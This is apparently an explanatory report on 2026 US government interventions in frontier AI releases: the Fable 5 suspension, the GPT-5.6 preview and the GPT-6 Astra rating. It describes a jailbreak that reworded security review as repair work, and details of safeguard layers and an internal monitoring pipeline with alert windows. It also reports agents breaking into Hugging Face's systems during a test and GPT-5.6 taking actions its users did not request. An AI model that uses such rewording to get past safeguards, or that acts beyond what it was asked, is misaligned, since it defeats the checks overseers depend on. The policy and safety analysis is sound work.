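The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this at the hearing, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the export-control bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

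In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it was not certain.

Anthropic may have had some warning of the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable the model. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, the company probably had only hours to respond, because a person close to it told Reuters that the administration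 made contact on the Friday of the order (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). The same person said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

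Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. Moussouris agreed, calling the results the normal work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

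More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the others hadn't read the paper. The letter therefore shows how much defenders wanted the model back, but adds little evidence about the jailbreak.

The government had a broader concern. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5. But the researchers used known and planted flaws, so their experiment couldn't show whether the same approach would get Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss. Officials who saw a simple change of wording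 get past a safeguard had good reason to ask what else the same approach could get the model to do.

Further tests could have answered that question, but the government ordered the suspension before running them with Anthropic. The order was also much broader than the finding. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to suspend Mythos 5, which vetted users could already access with fewer safeguards.

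Some critics suspected other motives for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but Amazon's report was real. Two weeks later, CNAS still described its severity as contested.

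Anthropic's strongest objection was that the government's standard, withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak, would stop nearly all new releases because every vendor's safeguards have such jailbreaks. It had said at launch that no model was likely to be fully resistant. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and found lesser jailbreaks, but not a universal one that would unblock a wide range of harmful tasks. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks.

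### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access, but the administration didn't explain how it had vetted them. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on knowing who the users were, as Anthropic had when it launched Glasswing.

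Fable 5 needed a different solution because anyone could use it. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a substantially different one.

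When the safeguards block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, which makes a false positive less harmful, though the weaker model's answer may not be good enough for a hard problem.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the government, because the earlier safeguards were in place when it issued the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls based on the risks the models "now presented", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In late July, the research group FAR.AI tested four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of the other two failed.

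### The safety margin and its cost

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique but conceded that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This added to a problem Fable 5 already had by design.

Every classifier makes mistakes, so its developer has to decide which way it should err. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In July, it published the categories that the classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

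| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
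| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Allow |

As an invented example, suppose users send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier misses ten of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 10,000. If a wider margin halves the misses but doubles the false positives, it stops five more harmful requests a day and blocks about 10,000 more legitimate ones. That could be a good trade if any of the five would have led to a serious attack and Opus 4.8 can handle most of the 10,000.

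The margin also helps explain the June dispute. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the model blocks only as a precaution. But to an outsider, getting past the margin looks the same as getting past a vital safeguard, because in both cases the model refuses a request and then complies with a reworded version. Anthropic hadn't yet published the categories when the researchers tested the model, so an official reading their report would have had trouble telling which of the two they had gotten past.

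After the relaunch, some users complained that the model restricted coding more tightly and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology refusals probably came from other safeguards, since Fable 5 already restricted some biology questions at launch. Anthropic promised to refine the coding classifier in the following weeks. Moussouris still objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", arguing that the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

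Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt it with customers. In September, it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). With no stored conversations to examine later, the automated checks presumably have to catch more misuse as it happens.

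### A severity score for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

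The scale's four criteria are easiest to see in an invented, harmless example. A classifier mistakes questions about setting up a guest network on a home router for hacking, and a user discovers that adding "please" gets past the block.

| Criterion | What it measures | The router example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because the router's manual has the same instructions |
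| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | Low, because it works only for this question |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill in using AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High, because one word is enough |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | Full score, because the user has posted it on a public forum |

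The result is CJS-0 because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, however easy or well known the technique is. If the gain were above zero, the assessor would add the four scores to get an initial level, which the assessor could then raise but not lower. The assessor could raise it, for example, if the jailbreak had revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely worked, or if the vendor had no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

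Because the scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak of one vendor's model can therefore become less severe because competitors release stronger models, even if the vendor never fixes it.

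The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks would probably rate CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence. Counting only what an attacker gains is reasonable, but a company that writes the scale and scores its own incidents has an obvious interest in low scores. CNAS proposes four similar criteria but wants the government to do the assessment. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and choose a proportionate response. This would have helped more in June than a better formula, because the two sides disagreed mainly about what the evidence showed.

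In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed an industry-wide counterpart to the draft, a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The rating covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

### What became of Anthropic's promises

On the day the government withdrew the controls, Anthropic made four commitments:

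- It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- It would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publication and join a planned federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
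- It would work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

None of these had a deadline or a specific amount, so they are hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal is the clearest progress on the fourth. Moussouris noted on Luta Security's blog that the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. The joint review of applicants for Specialized Access is another sign of closer cooperation.

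In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", a looser standard than the one it promised in June. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic selected the cases, and Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months.

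Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report a suspected cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the programme for letting researchers take part without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected vendors. However, the programme doesn't pay researchers, and it excludes jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons. It gives outsiders a direct route to the vendor, but a company that finds a jailbreak can still go to the government first. Lack of such a route was probably not the main problem in June, since the members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks.

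The government kept the power it had used. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic has promised to investigate quickly and notify the government if another report like Amazon's arrives, but officials have not promised to show the company their evidence before they act.

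## GPT-5.6: the US government approves the first customers

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers on 26 June 2026, the same day the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone, but the US government asked it to start with a smaller group. The models became generally available 13 days later, on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

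GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Officials were worried about hacking, and a person familiar with the request told Axios that they stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI rated Sol's cyber capability High, one level below the top rating, Critical. It gave Terra and Luna the same rating, which may be why the preview covered all three.

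### Who asked, and who approved the names

OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), contains little about how the process worked. Most of the details come from The Information, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, OpenAI's statements to journalists, and a memo to staff from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

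| | What OpenAI published | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | The US government | Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Axios) |
| How customers got in | OpenAI shared their participation with the government | OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan), or approved access "customer by customer" (Altman's memo, quoted by The Information) |
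| Number of customers | A small group | About 20 (Axios) |
| Next step | General availability in the coming weeks | More customers the following week (Axios), then a general release a "couple of weeks later" (Altman's memo) |

Who controlled access depends on whether officials had to approve each customer or OpenAI only had to tell them who was taking part. Altman's memo is the best evidence that the government had the final word, although he had some reason to blame officials for a delay his staff would dislike. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer.

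Preview customers could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) also lists Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI didn't disclose the customers' names or what kinds of organisations they were, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out, whereas Anthropic had named the launch partners of Project Glasswing.

It is also unclear who in government could end the preview. The two White House offices requested it, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Altman two days before the launch and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The only criterion on record for ending the preview comes from OpenAI, which told Axios that the government supported a broad launch soon, barring any concerns during further testing. Nobody published what would count as a concern, and testing too weak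 to find problems would also meet this criterion.

### What the preview was supposed to test

OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as a series of layers. A suspicious request could pass through them as follows:

1. The model itself may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to reject prohibited requests even when users disguise their intent.
2. If the model starts to answer, safety classifiers check the text for cyber or biological misuse as the model writes it.
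3. If a classifier flags a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reads the conversation.
4. If the larger model judges the answer to be prohibited, the system withholds it.
5. OpenAI may then review the account for a pattern across several conversations.

Any of these layers can get in the way of a legitimate user. OpenAI warned its preview customers to expect some wrongful blocks and delays, particularly in security work, where attack and defence can look alike at first. It said the preview was designed partly to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work reliably and efficiently.

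Suppose a bank's engineer has patched a flaw and asks Sol for code that triggers it, to confirm that the patch works. A classifier that checks only the answer would detect an exploit. The larger model also has the earlier messages, which show that the engineer is testing a patch, so it should allow the answer. If it blocks the answer anyway, OpenAI's logs show a blocked exploit, which looks like a success. OpenAI learns that the block was wrong only when the engineer complains. It said it planned to use such feedback before the wider release to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays and to improve how the safeguards interpret context.

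A small group of vetted customers is well suited to finding legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, but the results would apply mainly to businesses and programmers. A student who asks ChatGPT about computer viruses while studying for an exam might encounter quite different blocks.

The preview was much less useful for finding misuse. OpenAI relied instead on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single chip), and on outside experts, who kept attacking the safeguards during the preview.

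OpenAI also estimated how the model would behave with ordinary users before they had access to it. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, says the company took past ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. From these, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 35,000 similar conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Twenty companies could send that many requests quickly, but few of those requests would resemble the conversations in which harassment comes up.

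The simulation reuses conversations that people had with a weaker model, so it can't show what they would try with a stronger one. It also tests the model without the surrounding classifiers, so OpenAI needed real customers to measure wrongful blocks.

### What changed before 9 July

Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public that Thursday. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quoted a source saying the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after more testing and meetings. CAISI did the testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Anthropic had no such arrangement in June, when it had to work out from a verbal description which jailbreak worried the government.

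A White House official disputed the story. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases belong entirely to the companies.

Little is publicly known about what the preview changed. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models, and that the company hadn't answered the publication's questions by the time the article ran. The clearest change was that OpenAI began expanding access to the preview worldwide on 7 July, two days before it ended.

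OpenAI published a second safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on release day. It contains the same scores as the first report for health advice and for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and the same harassment forecast. These matches are consistent with OpenAI not changing the models between the reports, though it may have reused its earlier results.

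Unlike the June version, the July report's opening summary includes OpenAI's claim that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI concedes that this can cause friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 is similar but switches models automatically. A business that calls Sol from its own software would presumably have to build its own fallback.

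The tenfold figure doesn't measure how much of the additional blocked activity was harmful. The safeguards improved a great deal if most of it was, but mainly became more annoying if most of it was ordinary security work. It is also unclear whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview or had already set them this way in June.

OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the preview customers. In it, OpenAI promises to keep reducing the effect on harmless users and describes its approach as starting conservatively and improving with real-world use. At least some of the work OpenAI had hoped to do before the wider release was therefore left until afterward.

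At general release, OpenAI limited its most cyber-focused models to members of a trusted-access programme, who must log in with hardware-backed passkeys. It also added restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries, according to IT Brief UK. In August, it made GPT-5.6 available for government work. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that this came weeks after one of the advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. Both safety reports had already described GPT-5.6 as more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions its user hadn't asked for, though it rarely did so. The preview concentrated on misuse and wrongful blocks, so it was poorly suited to detecting this behaviour.

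### Executive Order 14409

The administration based its approach on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June, three and a half weeks before the preview. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking ability, so the process didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to launch. Under the order, a release would go through these stages:

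1. The government runs classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

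Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no maximum length for the partner phase and no condition for ending it, so a developer could comply fully and still not know when it could sell its model to everyone. GPT-5.6 went through a similar sequence, with about a month of government briefings and then 13 days with selected customers.

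BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a stricter May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

Section 3(c) has become the most quoted part of the order. Under this clause, the section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light relied on it.

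Government testing before release was already routine by then. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after public release. The James Madison Institute, an advocacy group, dates this testing to 2024 and says many other leading developers joined in May 2026. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 included cyber evaluations by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. With GPT-5.6, the government also limited who could use the model while testing continued.

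The Congressional Research Service notes that the older agreements did not make the tests public or cover every frontier developer. The order may have similar gaps. A developer can decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

### The framework that the White House didn't publish

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this to CBS News without giving details, and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and left the framework itself unclassified but unpublished.

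The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration declined to produce key documents in the autumn, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A coalition from the left and right has also asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the text.

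In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests of Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were among the few independent checks on Anthropic's claims. If the framework restricted sharing, such tests might come too late to influence a release.

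Later models are hard to trace through the process for the same reason. There is no clear public account of whether the NSA designated Google's Gemini 4 as a covered model, how long the government had it, or which partners got it early. Google had reviewed the draft, so it probably knew roughly what to expect, but its customers did not.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics from different political camps have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it an informal one, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The argument has four premises:

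1. In practice, a developer needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.
2. No statute gives the government the power to require that permission.
3. The government hasn't published the criteria for giving it.
4. A company that the government turns down has no way to appeal.

The White House rejects the claim about permission, and OpenAI also presented the preview as voluntary. OpenAI had been briefing officials since before the order against Fable 5, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But Altman posted on launch day that the company had been planning an "open access launch", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper argues that the Fable 5 order was an implicit threat to every developer. Consistent with this, OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to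 broader availability", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the release for longer. The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

The lack of a statute is easier to establish. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration would need an existing law or a new one from Congress to create a mandatory permit system, and it expects courts to stop any attempt to run one without such a law. The order doesn't invoke one. Calling the process voluntary avoids this problem, since the government needs no special legal power to make a request. It also makes the process harder to challenge. Legion LegalTech could sue over Fable 5 because the government had issued an order, but a company left off the GPT-5.6 list would have had to contest a request that OpenAI had accepted.

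The criteria were unclear in June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic of the policy argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The August framework may have clarified them for the developers who have read it. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and escape the "covered" label. That doesn't justify withholding the rest of the framework, which the government hasn't classified.

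The order contains a standard clause that prevents anyone from using it to enforce a right against the government. A customer that officials rejected in June therefore had little basis for an appeal, though it lost at most 13 days. The damage would be greater if a preview lasted longer or if officials picked customers for political reasons. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.6, but outsiders can't check because nobody has published the list of customers.

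Defenders of the request can accept most of this and still think the government was right to make it. According to DW, officials worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services, as they had with Fable 5. Congress hadn't created a process, the agencies hadn't finished theirs, and OpenAI wanted to launch within days. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

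Others object to the delay itself. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from cyber defenders and others. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Both harms were probably small over 13 days. Any security benefit from giving selected defenders a head start was probably small too, because maintainers in Project Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw. The preview is easier to justify as extra time for CAISI's tests.

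### Proposals in Congress

A statute could settle the questions of authority, criteria and appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The same limits would apply to restrictions on open-weight models, which users can download. The center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

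Other proposals address testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws.

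Congress could also build on the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that although the order rules out licensing, it lays the groundwork for a mandatory system by creating a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous. Officials would use the benchmark to identify which models to review. Congress would still have to decide how long a developer must wait after the review and what happens if the government misses its deadline.

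## GPT-6 Astra: one model with different capabilities for different customers

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company considers a model dangerous. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It released Astra two days later, because the framework allows the release of a dangerous model if the safeguards are strong enough.

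The strength of those safeguards depended on the customer. Ordinary users got a version that refused nearly every request to write an exploit. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that would complete most of those requests.

### How a rating becomes a release condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target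 given only a broad goal.

A new model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.
2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study.
4. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against them, and the evidence that they work.
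5. The group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
6. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, since it could cause harm before OpenAI sells it. OpenAI rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, so when it released them on 22 September, it gave them the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 generation instead of Astra's.

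The framework doesn't define how much risk may remain after the safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approved of the general approach to misuse but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The rule's strictness as an exit criterion therefore depends on the people applying it. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor.

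The rule for a Critical cyber model is stricter. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### Astra's path through the framework

OpenAI was already tightening its controls when it got its first worrying results on Astra. Earlier in the summer, AI agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it better isolated its research systems and expanded monitoring.

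On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal Astra workloads that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. A significant number of these workloads and OpenAI's largest planned training run were still paused on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

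The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and from longer trials by OpenAI's own experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that OpenAI had also used on GPT-5.6. Because Astra might have seen the flaws in that test during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

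In the trials, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of widely used software, but no hints. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. That copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

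Irregular, an outside security lab, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what counts as a well-defended target, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer. OpenAI's main motive was probably not publicity, as critics had suspected of the Claude Mythos Preview launch, because the rating also delayed the product and added to its safeguards.

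It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It paused some of the work, continued on a smaller scale, and restarted its largest run before it had formally confirmed the rating. The 2025 framework calls for a Critical standard but does not contain one. OpenAI could argue that the security requirements it introduced in August were that standard, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. At launch, outsiders could read a long list of safeguards but had no published standard to compare it with.

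### OpenAI's staff as the first users

OpenAI's employees used Astra for weeks before customers did, according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company's post for business customers. OpenAI had also recently limited another model, trained to work on long tasks, to internal use, which revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026).

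Before staff could use Astra to write code, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and permissions. OpenAI could block internal use if it failed. A period of restricted use followed before the company made Astra more widely available to employees. OpenAI also encrypted the stored copies of the model and monitored all work in which Astra used tools:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token.
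2. If they find something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent message.
5. The teams must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

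Under these targets, an agent could in the worst case keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. It could do a lot of damage in that time, so the monitoring is mainly useful for limiting an incident. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI says its experience with internal use shaped its customer safeguards, which include a version of this monitoring. The most detailed published figures come from a simulation of internal use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, and used an automated monitor to rate anything the models did without permission.

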